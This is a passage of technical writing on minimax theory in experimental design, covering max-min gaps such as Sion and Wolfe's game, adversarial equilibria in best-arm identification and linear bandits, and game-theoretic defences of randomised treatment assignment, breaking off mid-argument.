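The adversary wants his number to exceed the other player's, but by less than ½. We can also read the game as a battle over two fields. Each player divides one unit of force between the fields, and x and y are the amounts they send to the first. The adversary already has half a unit on the second.

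Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, list an optimal strategy for each player. The maximiser guarantees an expected payoff of at least ⅓ by playing 0, ½ and 1 with probability ⅓ each. The minimiser keeps that payoff to at most 3/7 by playing ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

These two strategies put both values between ⅓ and 3/7, but they don't prove that there is a gap. To prove that, we need to show that none of her strategies guarantees more than ⅓ and that none of his holds her below 3/7.

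- If x is below ½ with probability at most ⅓, he plays 1. She wins only when x is below ½, so she expects at most ⅓.
- If x is below ½ with probability greater than ⅓, he can find a y slightly below ½ such that x is below y with probability at least ⅓. If he plays it, she loses at least a third of the time and expects at most ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓.

Now consider his.

- If he plays 1 with probability at most 4/7, she plays 1 and wins whenever he doesn't. She expects at least 3/7.
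- If he plays 1 with probability greater than 4/7 and a number below ½ with probability at most 1/7, she plays 0. She expects more than 4/7 − 1/7 = 3/7.
- If he plays 1 with probability greater than 4/7 and a number below ½ with probability greater than 1/7, she plays a number just below ½. Close enough to ½, she wins with probability greater than 5/7, so she expects more than 5/7 − 2/7 = 3/7.

The maximin value is therefore ⅓, the minimax value is 3/7, and the gap is 2/21, or about 0.095.

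The payoff jumps at y = x and y = x + ½. At those points it lies strictly between the values on either side, so it is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous. If we award every tie to the same player, the payoff becomes semicontinuous in the sense Kneser's theorem requires, and the gap closes.

Each player wants to be just below ½ and closer to it than the other, so on a small interval they are playing the larger-integer game. Aspect and Ewerhart show this by restricting the players to an evenly spaced grid that includes ½.

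| Who has to choose from the grid | Value |
|---|---|
| Only the experimenter | 1/3 |
| Both players | 2/5 |
| Only the adversary | 3/7 |

The player who is free to choose any number can always get closer to ½ than the one on the grid.

Finitely additive strategies let a player choose a position below ½ but closer to it than any particular number below ½, and the answer again depends on how we assign the undefined payoffs. Khan and colleagues find an equilibrium payoff of 0.4 if both players can get equally close to ½, and ⅓ if the adversary can get closer. They also report that a different rule, due to Yanovskaya, gives √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

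Replacing a continuous game with a grid, as experimenters usually do to solve it on a computer, can hide a gap between its max-min and min-max values. These values are equal in every finite game with mixed strategies, so the computer returns a single number however fine the grid is. When Aspect and Ewerhart used an odd number of steps, so that 1/2 was not on the grid, the value was 3/7. Small changes to the payoff rule, meant to keep the missing tie line in the game, gave 2/5, 1/3 or 1/2. A value of 1/2 is higher than both values of the original game.

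The gap is also fragile. When the adversary's head start is strictly between ⅓ and 1, the gap appears only at exactly ½. In this range, both values are ½ if the head start is below ½ and ⅓ if it is above ½.

### Changed information: an adversary who sees the draw

In all these games, the second mover knows the first mover's probabilities but not the result of her draw. Kallus points out that this is the only reason randomising helps the researcher in his treatment game.

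Suppose the adversary in the game with experiments A and B sees which experiment she has drawn before he picks a model. He now has four pure strategies, each specifying which model he picks if she draws A and which he picks if she draws B.

| | Always 1 | Always 2 | 2 after A, 1 after B | 1 after A, 2 after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Experiment B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

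The third reply gives her the lowest payoff in both rows, so if she runs A with probability p, she expects 1 − p. Her best choice is to run B every time and get 1, so randomising doesn't raise her guarantee. This is true of any game in which the adversary sees the draw, because her expected payoff is then an average of the guarantees of her pure strategies, and an average can't exceed the best of them.

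The new game has no gap, because B and the third reply form an equilibrium, and its max-min and min-max values are both 1. The drop from 1.5 to 1 is a difference between two games, and equals the adversary's gain from seeing the draw.

A partial leak hurts her less. Suppose he sees the draw with probability s and otherwise knows only her probabilities. If she keeps running A with probability ¼, she guarantees 1.5 − 0.75s, or 1.25 when s = ⅓. Once s exceeds ⅔, she does better by always running B.

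### A gap, a missing equilibrium and several equilibria

Three different situations can all look like a failure of the theory.

| | Are the values equal? | Equilibrium pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gap | No | None, and no ε-equilibrium for small ε | Sion and Wolfe's game |
| Missing equilibrium | Yes | None, but an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0 | Whitmeyer's game with ordinary probabilities |
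| Several equilibria | Yes | More than one, all with the same payoff | Experiments A, B and C |

In Whitmeyer's game, the experimenter can guarantee a payoff just below 0 by naming a large integer, and the adversary can keep her payoff to just above 0 by doing the same. The max-min and min-max values are therefore both 0. Neither player can secure exactly 0, because for any strategy the opponent can name an integer with a higher score. The experimenter loses almost nothing by choosing a very large integer and announcing it.

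When the gap is strict, announcing her strategy can lower the experimenter's payoff, and no better choice of strategy will recover the loss. In Sion and Wolfe's game, she can count on ⅓ if the adversary knows her probabilities and could reach 3/7 if she knew his. If neither knows the other's, the theory gives only this range for her payoff. Both players have optimal strategies in that game, so finding one for each side doesn't show that the max-min and min-max values are equal.

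When there are several equilibria, as with experiment C, she can pick any of her equilibrium strategies without lowering her guarantee.

Khan and colleagues use "gap" in a different sense, for a game that has a value but no equilibrium, as in Whitmeyer's game but not Sion and Wolfe's. The finitely additive strategies that Khan and colleagues use close this kind of gap, because limits of ε-equilibria as ε shrinks to zero are themselves equilibria.

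## How does an experimenter rule out rival hypotheses against a randomised adversary?

An experimenter has three coins. One lands heads only 1 per cent of the time, and the other two are fair. Her data so far point to coin 1 as the odd one, and she wants to rule out the two rival hypotheses, that it is coin 2 and that it is coin 3.

In Chernoff's game, the experimenter treats her best guess as the truth and chooses a coin to toss, while the adversary chooses a rival hypothesis. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, solve the game for any number of coins. The table gives the average evidence per toss if coin 1 is the odd one.

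| | Rival: coin 2 is odd | Rival: coin 3 is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Toss coin 1 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Toss coin 2 | 1.614 | 0 |
| Toss coin 3 | 0 | 1.614 |

Tossing coin 1 gives the same evidence against both rivals, because both imply that coin 1 is fair. Tossing coin 2 gives evidence against only the first rival, but that evidence is strong, because a head is 50 times as likely if coin 2 is fair as if it is the odd one.

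If the adversary has to name one rival first, the experimenter tosses the coin he names and gets 1.614. If he picks a rival with a fair draw, coins 2 and 3 each give her 0.807 on average, and coin 1, the one she suspects, gives her 0.637. She can guarantee 0.807 by dividing all her tosses evenly between coins 2 and 3, so these two strategies form an equilibrium.

With k coins, let a be the evidence from tossing the suspected coin, coin 1, and b the evidence from tossing the coin that the rival hypothesis names. The value of the game is the larger of a and b/(k − 1). With twelve coins, b/11 is 0.147, which is less than a, so the experimenter should toss coin 1 every time.

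Meeter and colleagues simulated a case of the second kind, with twelve coins, one landing heads 45 per cent of the time and the rest 50 per cent. Tossing the currently suspected coin took 6,060 tosses on average, against 24,206 for tossing coins at random. This ratio is about one quarter, while the ratio predicted from the game is one sixth. Much of the difference comes from the start of the experiment, when the experimenter doesn't yet know which coin to suspect and may solve the wrong game.

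The start also matters in cases of the first kind. In a simulation with three coins, Chernoff's procedure took 201 tosses on average. A variant that always tosses the coin specified in the likeliest rival hypothesis took 115, although both rules should gather evidence at the same rate in the long run.

### Two arms and three arms

The means of the treatment arms can vary continuously, so the adversary has infinitely many alternatives. Suppose there are two arms and arm 1 is the best. The alternatives are then all pairs of means (ϑ₁, ϑ₂) with ϑ₂ ≥ ϑ₁. These pairs form a half-plane, which is convex.

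With three arms, the alternatives to "arm 1 is best" are the states in which arm 2 or arm 3 does at least as well as arm 1. Arm 2 is best in the state (0.5, 0.6, 0), and arm 3 is best in (0.5, 0, 0.6). The midpoint of these two states is (0.5, 0.3, 0.3), where arm 1 is best, so the set of alternatives is not convex.

For Gaussian arms with standard deviation 1, the evidence from arm i is (θᵢ − ϑᵢ)²/2, which is convex in ϑᵢ. With two arms, Sion's theorem therefore applies even if the adversary must choose a single state. This is why the earlier example with true means of 1 and 0 had no gap, with both values equal to 0.125.

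The same holds for yes-or-no outcomes. Garivier and Kaufmann show that with two arms the adversary does best by choosing a common mean equally far, in KL divergence, from both true means. If one drug cures 90 per cent of patients and the other 50 per cent, he proposes that both cure 71.5 per cent. A patient on either drug then gives 0.102 nats of evidence against his proposal on average, and the experimenter's optimal allocation puts 53.8 per cent of patients on the better drug.

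For any number of arms, Garivier and Kaufmann study the maximin problem

v = sup over p of inf over ϑ of Σᵢ pᵢ KL(θᵢ, ϑᵢ),

in which the adversary replies to the allocation with a single alternative. Letting him randomise doesn't change v, only what he can achieve by moving first.

### Means of 1, 0 and 0

Suppose three Gaussian arms have true means 1, 0 and 0, and each reading has standard deviation 1. Against an allocation p, the adversary can make arm 2 as good as arm 1 by moving both to a common mean m and leaving arm 3 alone. The experimenter then gets p₁(1 − m)²/2 + p₂m²/2. This is smallest when m is the weighted average of the two true means, m = p₁/(p₁ + p₂), and it then equals

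p₁p₂ / (2(p₁ + p₂)).

The formula for arm 3 is the same, with p₃ in place of p₂. The guarantee is the smaller of the two values, so the experimenter does best by giving arms 2 and 3 equal shares x, which leaves 1 − 2x for arm 1. The guarantee is then x(1 − 2x)/(2(1 − x)), which is largest where 1 − 4x + 2x² = 0, at x = 1 − √2/2 ≈ 0.293. The optimal allocation is therefore about (0.414, 0.293, 0.293), and the maximin value is (√2 − 1)²/2 ≈ 0.0858. Splitting the measurements equally would guarantee 0.0833, about 3 per cent less.

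Suppose instead that the adversary moves first and names a single state. He has to close a distance of 1 between arm 1 and another arm, so at least one of the two moves by ½ or more. The experimenter measures that arm and gets at least (½)²/2 = 0.125. He can limit her to exactly 0.125 by naming (0.5, 0.5, 0). The gap is therefore 0.125 − 0.0858 ≈ 0.039.

The adversary closes the gap between the max-min and min-max values by drawing one of two states with equal probability. Each state uses the common mean 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586, which is the adversary's best reply to the optimal allocation.

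| | Alternative (0.586, 0.586, 0) | Alternative (0.586, 0, 0.586) | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure arm 1 | 0.0858 | 0.0858 | 0.0858 |
| Measure arm 2 | 0.1716 | 0 | 0.0858 |
| Measure arm 3 | 0 | 0.1716 | 0.0858 |

The experimenter gets 0.0858 on average, whichever arm she measures. The mixture works because she can no longer concentrate on the one inferior arm that the adversary has changed. Each inferior arm moves only half the time, so he can move it further, by 0.586, and move arm 1 by only 0.414. Mixing evenly between (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) would gain him nothing, because measuring arm 1 would still give her 0.125.

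The gap widens as the number of arms grows. With one arm at mean 1 and r arms at mean 0, the same calculation gives a value of 1/(2(1 + √r)²). An adversary who uses a single alternative can still hold the experimenter only to 0.125, since that alternative has to change only two arms. With r = 9 the value is 1/32, a quarter of 0.125, and she gives a quarter of her measurements to the best arm and a twelfth to each of the others.

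### The equilibrium for any number of arms

Qin and Russo solve the game for any number of arms when the payoff is evidence per unit of cost. Each measurement of arm i costs Cᵢ, which can include money, time or the harm to a patient who gets an inferior treatment.

Let arm 1 be the best, and let mⱼ be the average of θ₁ and θⱼ, weighted by the shares of measurements:

mⱼ = (p₁θ₁ + pⱼθⱼ) / (p₁ + pⱼ).

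The adversary moves arms 1 and j to mⱼ and leaves the other arms unchanged, which makes the two arms equal while giving the experimenter as little evidence as possible. Two conditions determine the experimenter's equilibrium allocation.

- **Information balance.** The sum p₁ KL(θ₁, mⱼ) + pⱼ KL(θⱼ, mⱼ) is the same for every inferior arm j.
- **Exploitation rate.** The ratios Cⱼ KL(θ₁, mⱼ) / (C₁ KL(θⱼ, mⱼ)), added up over the inferior arms, equal 1.

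For Gaussian arms with equal standard deviations, the second condition becomes C₁p₁² = Σⱼ Cⱼpⱼ². It holds in the example with equal costs, because 0.414² ≈ 0.172 and 2 × 0.293² ≈ 0.172.

Once the experimenter fixes the best arm's share of measurements, information balance alone determines how she divides the rest among the inferior arms. Costs therefore affect the allocation only by changing the best arm's share.

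Exactly one allocation meets both conditions, by an argument that Qin and Russo adapt from Garivier and Kaufmann:

1. Write xⱼ for pⱼ/p₁. Divided by p₁, the sum in the information-balance condition depends only on xⱼ, and it rises steadily from 0 towards KL(θ₁, θⱼ) as xⱼ grows.
2. Choose a common level y for these sums. Each inferior arm then needs one particular xⱼ to reach it.
3. As y rises, all the xⱼ rise, and the total in the exploitation-rate condition climbs continuously from 0 to infinity. It equals 1 at exactly one y.

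The adversary plays K − 1 alternatives, one for each inferior arm. Alternative j moves arms 1 and j to mⱼ, and he plays it with probability

qⱼ = v Cⱼ / KL(θⱼ, mⱼ),

where v is the value of the game. These probabilities add up to 1, so 1/v = Σⱼ Cⱼ / KL(θⱼ, mⱼ).

### The two best-response checks

To prove that these strategies form an equilibrium pair, Qin and Russo check each against the other.

Any alternative must make some arm j at least as good as arm 1, and moving both arms to mⱼ does this while giving the experimenter the least evidence. Information balance makes the K − 1 alternatives of this form equally good for the adversary, so every mixture of them is a best response to p*.

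For the experimenter's side, suppose she measures an inferior arm j. Only alternative j changes this arm, so her average evidence is qⱼ KL(θⱼ, mⱼ) = vCⱼ, which is v per unit of cost. Arm 1 moves in every alternative, and its average evidence is

Σⱼ qⱼ KL(θ₁, mⱼ) = v Σⱼ Cⱼ KL(θ₁, mⱼ) / KL(θⱼ, mⱼ) = vC₁

by the exploitation-rate condition. Every arm gives v per unit of cost, and so does every allocation. The adversary's strategy is therefore equalising, and p* is a best response to it.

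Suppose that each measurement in the three-arm example costs 1 to run, plus 1 for the health a patient loses on an inferior arm, so the arms cost 1, 2 and 2. The exploitation-rate condition gives the allocation (½, ¼, ¼), the common mean is ⅔, and the adversary again plays each alternative half the time. A measurement of arm 1 gives (⅓)²/2 = 1/18 of evidence on average and costs 1. A measurement of arm 2 gives ½ × (⅔)²/2 = 1/9 and costs 2. Both arms give 1/18 per unit of cost, which is the value of the game.

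The adversary's probabilities can be very uneven. With equal costs and true means of 1, 0.5 and 0, the experimenter's optimal allocation is about (0.469, 0.464, 0.067). The adversary chooses the alternative in which arm 2 catches up with arm 1 with probability 0.92, and the one in which arm 3 does with probability 0.08. The value of the game is 0.0292, a little below the 0.0313 he could achieve by always playing the state (0.75, 0.75, 0). Randomising helps him most when several inferior arms are about equally close to the best.

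The best arm does not always get the largest share of samples. Garivier and Kaufmann give an example with cure rates of 50, 10 and 2 per cent, where the optimal shares are about 39, 42 and 19 per cent.

### Shares of spending

Qin and Russo make the cost-adjusted payoff linear by describing the experimenter's strategy as shares of spending instead of shares of measurements. Let

wᵢ = pᵢCᵢ / Σₖ pₖCₖ.

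The payoff against ϑ is then Σᵢ wᵢ KL(θᵢ, ϑᵢ)/Cᵢ, which is linear in w. Each p corresponds to exactly one w, so the change of variables doesn't change the guarantees or the equilibria.

This explains why an even mix of runs in the earlier example yielded 0.8 per unit of cost, when the two experiments yielded 0.75 and 1 separately. The first experiment costs four times as much as the second, so it accounts for four fifths of the total cost, and ⅘ × 0.75 + ⅕ × 1 = 0.8.

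Qin and Russo use the spending shares to prove that the equilibrium is unique. They write the maximin problem in terms of w and show with Lagrange multipliers that any solution satisfies both conditions, which only p* does. A shorter proof uses the fact that equilibria in zero-sum games are interchangeable. If p̃ is another equilibrium strategy, the adversary's q* must be a best response to it too, so each alternative in q* must give the experimenter the lowest payoff against p̃ of any alternative of its kind. So p̃ must produce the same common means mⱼ as p*, and therefore the same ratios pⱼ/p₁, which makes the two allocations equal.

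The adversary's only best responses to p* are the K − 1 alternatives, so any equilibrium strategy for the adversary is a mixture of them. Under p*, the experimenter measures every arm with positive probability. If one arm had a higher expected payoff per unit of cost than another, she could beat v by shifting spending to it, so every arm must give v per unit of cost. Each proportion qⱼ in the adversary's mixture must therefore equal vCⱼ/KL(θⱼ, mⱼ).

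Costs also connect this game to an older problem, in which a doctor treats patients one after another and wants as few as possible to get an inferior treatment. In the three-arm example, let the running cost of a measurement shrink to zero so that only the harm counts. The best arm's share then approaches 1, each common mean approaches θ₁, and 1/v approaches

Σⱼ (θ₁ − θⱼ) / KL(θⱼ, θ₁),

a formula that Lai and Robbins published in 1985. It equals 4 here, so with n patients in all, the unavoidable harm grows like 4 ln n.

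Taking harm into account makes the experiment only slightly longer. The allocation that minimises the experiment's length, (0.414, 0.293, 0.293), needs about 11.7 ln n measurements and causes harm of about 6.8 ln n. The allocation (½, ¼, ¼) needs 12 ln n measurements and causes harm of 6 ln n, so the experiment is 3 per cent longer and does 12 per cent less harm.

### A sample-size bound from two alternatives

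An equilibrium mixture also limits how quickly a procedure can find the best arm, even if the procedure adapts to the data. The limit applies to any procedure that names the wrong arm with probability at most δ, whatever the true means are.

1. If the true means are (1, 0, 0), the procedure names arm 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. In any alternative it names arm 1 with probability at most δ. Its data must therefore distinguish the two states, and the KL divergence between the data they produce must be at least (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ). Call this number L. For small δ it is close to ln(1/δ).
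2. That divergence equals Σᵢ E[Nᵢ] KL(θᵢ, ϑᵢ), where E[Nᵢ] is the expected number of measurements of arm i when the true means are (1, 0, 0).
3. The sum is therefore at least L for each of the adversary's two alternatives, and so is its average over them.
4. Under the even mixture, each measurement contributes 0.0858 on average, whichever arm it is. The expected total number of measurements is therefore at least L/0.0858, or about 11.7 L.

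The best single alternative, (0.5, 0.5, 0), allows the experimenter to gain up to 0.125 nats of information per measurement, so it gives a bound of only 8 L measurements. For an error probability of 5 per cent, L is 2.65, and the bound is 30.9 measurements with a randomised adversary and 21.2 with the single alternative. With ten arms, the bounds are 32 L and 8 L respectively.

Both alternatives in the mixture have tied best arms, so the procedure has no unique best arm to name. One can avoid this by raising the mean of the second tied arm slightly, so that the procedure has to name it, and then letting the increase shrink to zero.

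Garivier and Kaufmann get 11.7 L without a mixture. They treat the procedure's own expected shares as an allocation, and some alternative limits the procedure's average evidence to at most v. In this setting, the equality of the two values shows that two alternatives are enough to prove 11.7 L, but it doesn't improve the number. Anyone can check the two alternatives with the table above. Garivier and Kaufmann also give a procedure whose average number of measurements approaches 11.7 ln(1/δ) as δ shrinks, so the constant can't be improved.

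The mixture solves a further problem in Qin and Russo's setting, where nobody imposes an error limit δ. They require only that a procedure's total cost grows more slowly than any power of the population size n in each state. The probability of a wrong choice in state ϑ is then at most c(ϑ)/n^(1 − ε) for any small ε, but the constant c(ϑ) can differ between states and may have no upper limit over the infinite set of alternatives. In that case, Step 1 gives no single lower bound that holds for every alternative. The equilibrium mixture uses only K − 1 states, so the largest of their constants is finite, and averaging still shows that the total cost grows at least as fast as (1/v) ln n.

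### Testing for any difference

Sometimes the experimenter only wants to know whether the arms differ at all. Singh and Davidov (2020), in *On Bayes and Nash experimental designs for hypothesis testing problems*, treat this question, which statisticians usually answer with an analysis of variance, as a game. The experimenter chooses the share pᵢ of subjects in each group, and the adversary chooses group means μᵢ of which at least two differ by d or more. Her payoff is

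Σᵢ pᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)², where μ̄ = Σᵢ pᵢμᵢ,

which is the variance of the group means, weighted by the size of the groups. The larger it is, the more likely the test is to detect the difference.

Suppose there are three groups, d = 4, and the experimenter must put half of her subjects in each of two groups. The adversary sets one group's mean to −2, another's to 2 and the third's to 0.

| | Groups 1 and 2 differ most | Groups 1 and 3 differ most | Groups 2 and 3 differ most |
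|---|---|---|---|
| Use groups 1 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Use groups 1 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Use groups 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

With pure strategies, the maximin value is 1 and the minimax value is 4. If both players randomise evenly, the value is 2. But if the experimenter draws a pair of groups at random, every experiment leaves out one group, and Singh and Davidov call the spread of payoffs unsatisfying. If she can divide her subjects among the groups in any proportions, she does better by putting a third in each, which guarantees a payoff of 8/3.

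A balanced experiment does better than a lottery between two-group experiments because it compares all three pairs of groups at once. The payoff is concave, not linear, in the share of subjects assigned to each group, so a fixed division of subjects is not equivalent to a random draw between experiments.

The adversary still has to randomise, because if he named one pair of groups in advance, the experimenter would use only those two and get a payoff of 4. Choosing among the three pairs with equal probability limits the experimenter to 8/3, and Singh and Davidov prove that this is the least favourable prior. The equilibrium strategies stay the same if the payoff is instead the power of the test, the probability that it detects the difference.

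The adversary doesn't have to randomise in the second game, which compares several treatments with a control. In every state he can choose, no treatment is worse than the control, and the improvements add up to at least d. Any average of two such states also meets these requirements, so his set of states is convex. The payoff is also convex in the means, so at equilibrium he can choose a single state, in which all the treatments are equally good. The experimenter puts half of her subjects in the control group and divides the rest equally among the treatments. With two treatments and d = 4, each treatment improves on the control by 2, and the value of the game is 1.

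### Questions with several correct answers

Suppose an experimenter wants to name one drug that lowers blood pressure, or to report that neither of two drugs does. Both drugs lower it by 1 on average, so naming either is correct. Each reading has standard deviation 1. Degenne and Koolen use a question of this form to show what changes when more than one answer is correct.

To defend the answer "drug 1", she has to rule out the states in which drug 1 has a mean of 0 or more. Measurements of drug 2 don't help, so she should measure only drug 1, which gives ½ a unit of evidence per measurement. By symmetry, she can defend "drug 2" by measuring only drug 2. Both allocations are optimal and need about 2 ln(1/δ) measurements on average. If she splits her measurements evenly, she collects only ¼ of a unit of evidence per measurement for either answer and needs about 4 ln(1/δ) measurements.

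The set of optimal allocations is always convex when only one answer is correct, but it need not be convex when several are. For each answer, the guarantee is an infimum of linear functions of the allocation, so it is concave and a minimax theorem applies. The experimenter then picks the answer with the largest guarantee, and a maximum of concave functions need not be concave.

The lower bound also needs a new argument. If both drugs work, a procedure that names each drug in half its runs is always right, but it needs to be sure about drug 1 only in the runs that name drug 1. The inequality in step 1 then requires only about half as much evidence against any one alternative. Degenne and Koolen's argument from the adversary's equilibrium mixture, described earlier, avoids this problem. For any question of this kind, their bound is ln(1/δ)/v for small δ, where v is the value for the correct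 answer that is easiest to defend.

This causes a problem for an experimenter who keeps recomputing the optimal allocation from her latest estimates. If these are −1.01 and −0.99, she should measure only drug 1, and if they are −0.99 and −1.01, only drug 2. If the estimates keep switching order, she splits her measurements between the drugs, which she should avoid. Degenne and Koolen's remedy is to choose an answer and stick with it.

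### Arms that share parameters

So far, measuring one arm has given no information about another. In a linear bandit, each arm's mean is a weighted sum of the same unknown parameters, with known weights, so measuring one arm can help predict the mean of another.

Liu and colleagues give an example with two parameters, whose true values are 1 and 0. Arm 1 measures the first parameter, arm 2 measures the second, and arm 3 measures the first multiplied by −2, so the means are 1, 0 and −2 and arm 1 is best. All readings have standard deviation 1, so arm 3 gives four times as much evidence about the first parameter as arm 1 does. The optimal allocation spends ⅔ of the measurements on arm 2, ⅓ on arm 3 and none on arm 1, even though arm 1 is the best arm. It guarantees 2/9 ≈ 0.222 units of evidence per measurement, while measuring only arms 1 and 2 guarantees at most 0.125.

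The adversary's equilibrium strategy here is a single state, in which both parameters equal ⅔. Arms 2 and 3 each give evidence of 2/9 against it, and arm 1 gives 1/18. Making arm 3 the best would always give the experimenter more evidence than making arm 2 the best, so he never needs to do it, and information balance fails. His set of alternatives is not convex, yet there is no gap between the max-min and min-max values. Qin and Russo's uniqueness result doesn't carry over to linear bandits either. If arm 3 measured the negative of the first parameter, it would be exactly as informative as arm 1, and the experimenter could divide half of her measurements between the two in any way.

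Degenne, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Gamification of Pure Exploration for Linear Bandits*, start from the usual game, in which the adversary randomises over parameter values and the max-min and min-max values are equal by Sion's theorem. The adversary's options in that game depend on the correct answer, which a real experimenter doesn't know. So they let her choose an answer as well as an allocation, and let the adversary prepare one reply for each possible answer. A wrong answer gives her a payoff of zero, because he can reply with the true state, and no data count as evidence against it. The value of the game therefore doesn't change.

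If the experimenter randomises over arms and answers separately, her payoff may not be quasi-concave in her strategy, so Sion's theorem doesn't apply. Suppose that, against some set of replies, arm A earns 1 with answer 1, arm B earns 1 with answer 2, and the other two combinations earn 0. Halfway between the two good combinations, she tosses one coin for the arm and another for the answer, so the two match only half the time and she earns ½. A quasi-concave payoff would be at least 1 there, because both good combinations earn 1.

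Degenne and colleagues restore convexity by letting the experimenter randomise over pairs of an arm and an answer. She can then flip one coin to choose between "A with 1" and "B with 2", and her payoff is 1. The max-min and min-max values are equal again because the payoff is linear in the probabilities of the pairs and there are finitely many pairs.

The same device makes the blood-pressure question formally convex. An even mixture of "measure drug 1 and answer drug 1" with "measure drug 2 and answer drug 2" contributes ¼ towards each answer, or ½ in total, which is the value of the game. But the experimenter can't add evidence for one answer to evidence for the other. She needs about 2 ln(1/δ) measurements if she tosses a coin once to choose a drug and keeps measuring that drug, but about 4 ln(1/δ) if she tosses the coin again before every measurement.

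## Is it optimal to randomise who receives the treatment?

In the treatment game, the experimenter gives the treatment to half of n people, and the adversary chooses μ, the list of outcomes to expect from them. Let ⟨W, μ⟩ stand for Σᵢ Wᵢμᵢ, the total of the μᵢ in the treated group minus the total in the untreated group. Leaving out the constant factor 1/n², the loss of a design p is

L(p, μ) = Σ over W of p(W) ⟨W, μ⟩².

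The experimenter wants a small loss, and the adversary picks μ from a set M to make it large.

Complete randomisation makes every way of choosing half of the people for treatment equally likely. Statisticians have long used games to defend this design. Kallus recalls that R. A. Fisher, the early champion of randomised experiments, justified them by imagining a game against the Devil. Wu (1981), in *On the Robustness and Efficiency of Some Randomized Designs*, showed that complete randomisation protects an experimenter whose model of the outcomes is wrong, and Li (1983), in *Minimaxity for Randomized Designs*, generalised parts of that work.

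### Complete randomisation and the outlier

M has to limit the size of μ. One of Kallus's choices for M is the set of all μ at which complete randomisation has a loss of at most 1. The worst-case loss of any other design is then the largest possible ratio of its loss to that of complete randomisation. An equilibrium pair proves that no design has a lower worst-case loss than the design in the pair.

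1. Half of the people get the treatment, so adding the same number to every μᵢ doesn't change ⟨W, μ⟩. We can therefore shift the μᵢ until they add up to 0.
2. Under complete randomisation, WᵢWⱼ averages −1/(n − 1) for any two different people, because anyone's own group has one place fewer left for the others than the opposite group has. The loss then works out at n/(n − 1) × Σᵢ μᵢ². It depends only on the length of μ and not on its direction, so it is exactly 1 everywhere on the boundary of M.
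3. Now let the adversary choose an outlier, with μᵢ = 1 for one person and 0 for everyone else. Whichever group that person joins, ⟨W, μ⟩ is 1 or −1, so every assignment has a loss of 1. Complete randomisation does too, which puts the outlier in M.
4. Complete randomisation keeps the loss to at most 1 whatever the adversary does, and the outlier keeps it at 1 whatever the experimenter does. The value is 1.

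The adversary doesn't need to randomise here. His outlier makes the experimenter indifferent between all designs, good and bad.

Kallus proves the result for any M that stays the same when we relabel the people. Relabelling the people at random before using any design turns it into complete randomisation. Each relabelling leaves the worst-case loss unchanged, because M also contains the relabelled μ. The worst-case loss of a mixture of designs is at most the average of their worst-case losses, so complete randomisation does at least as well as the original design. An experimenter who assumes nothing about how people differ therefore can't improve on complete randomisation, a result Kallus calls "no free lunch".

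### One partition with random labels

Many experimenters prefer to look for the most balanced split of the participants into two halves and toss a coin to decide which half gets the treatment. The coin toss makes the estimate correct on average, but it doesn't protect against a large error.

Four people can be split into two pairs in three ways. The table gives the loss of each split against the outlier and against the μ in M that maximises the loss of the split "1 and 2 against 3 and 4". That μ is √3/4 for people 1 and 2 and −√3/4 for people 3 and 4.

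| Design | Outlier | Aligned with 1, 2 against 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 against 3 and 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 against 2 and 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 against 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Complete randomisation | 1 | 1 |

Each of the three fixed splits therefore has a worst-case loss of 3. For n people, the worst-case loss of a fixed split is n × (n − 1)/n = n − 1, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With 100 people, a fixed split can have 99 times the loss of complete randomisation.

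Kallus constructed an example in which this happens to an experimenter who balances the groups carefully. Each person has one measurement, and the outcomes alternate between high and low as the measurement doubles, so people with neighbouring measurements have opposite outcomes. The most balanced split, whose groups have the most similar average measurements, puts all the high outcomes into one group. With 64 people, the variance of the estimated effect is 4/63 ≈ 0.063 under complete randomisation and 8/64 = 0.125 if she pairs similar people and treats one of each pair. If she uses only the most balanced split, the variance is 4, and adding people doesn't reduce it.

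Kallus concedes that the example is contrived, but argues that judging it so requires some idea of how outcomes usually depend on measurements, and that this idea belongs in M.

### When the adversary has to randomise too

Suppose the adversary can choose only one of three lists for the four people: (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) or (1, −1, −1, 1). Each list is aligned with one of the three splits.

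| | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 against 3 and 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 against 2 and 4 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 against 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

If the adversary names a single list first, the experimenter picks a split that balances it perfectly, and he gets 0. If he draws a list at random, every split has an average loss of 16/3. If she uses complete randomisation, her expected loss is also 16/3, whichever list he chooses. The value of the game with randomised strategies is therefore 16/3.

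The adversary gains from randomising even if he isn't limited to the three lists and can choose any μ with every μᵢ between −1 and 1, which is a convex set. The largest loss he can guarantee with a single list is 4, for example with (1, −1, −1, −1). She can always hold the loss to 4 by putting the largest and smallest μᵢ in one group and the middle two in the other, because the difference between the totals is then at most 2. By randomising over the three lists he still gets 16/3. Sion's theorem doesn't apply to single lists because it requires the loss to be quasi-concave in μ, and the loss is convex. Once he can randomise, the expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities and she has finitely many assignments, so the max-min and min-max values are equal.

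### Outcomes with known limits

Complete randomisation is the best design in Kallus's game if the experimenter must treat exactly half of the people and estimate the effect by the difference between the group averages. Hull (2026), in *Optimal Experimental Design and Estimation when Potential Outcomes are Bounded*, drops both restrictions and assumes that every outcome lies between two known limits, as yes-or-no outcomes do. Complete randomisation is then slightly worse than tossing a fair coin for each person separately.

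Let the limits be 0 and 1. The experimenter's estimate is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes plus a constant, and both the weights and the constant can depend on the assignment. Hull requires the estimate to rise by t if every person's treatment effect rises by t while the midpoint of their two outcomes stays the same. Most common estimators meet this requirement.

1. The demand means that the treated people's weights, minus the untreated people's weights, add up to 2. The squares of n such weights add up to at least 4/n.
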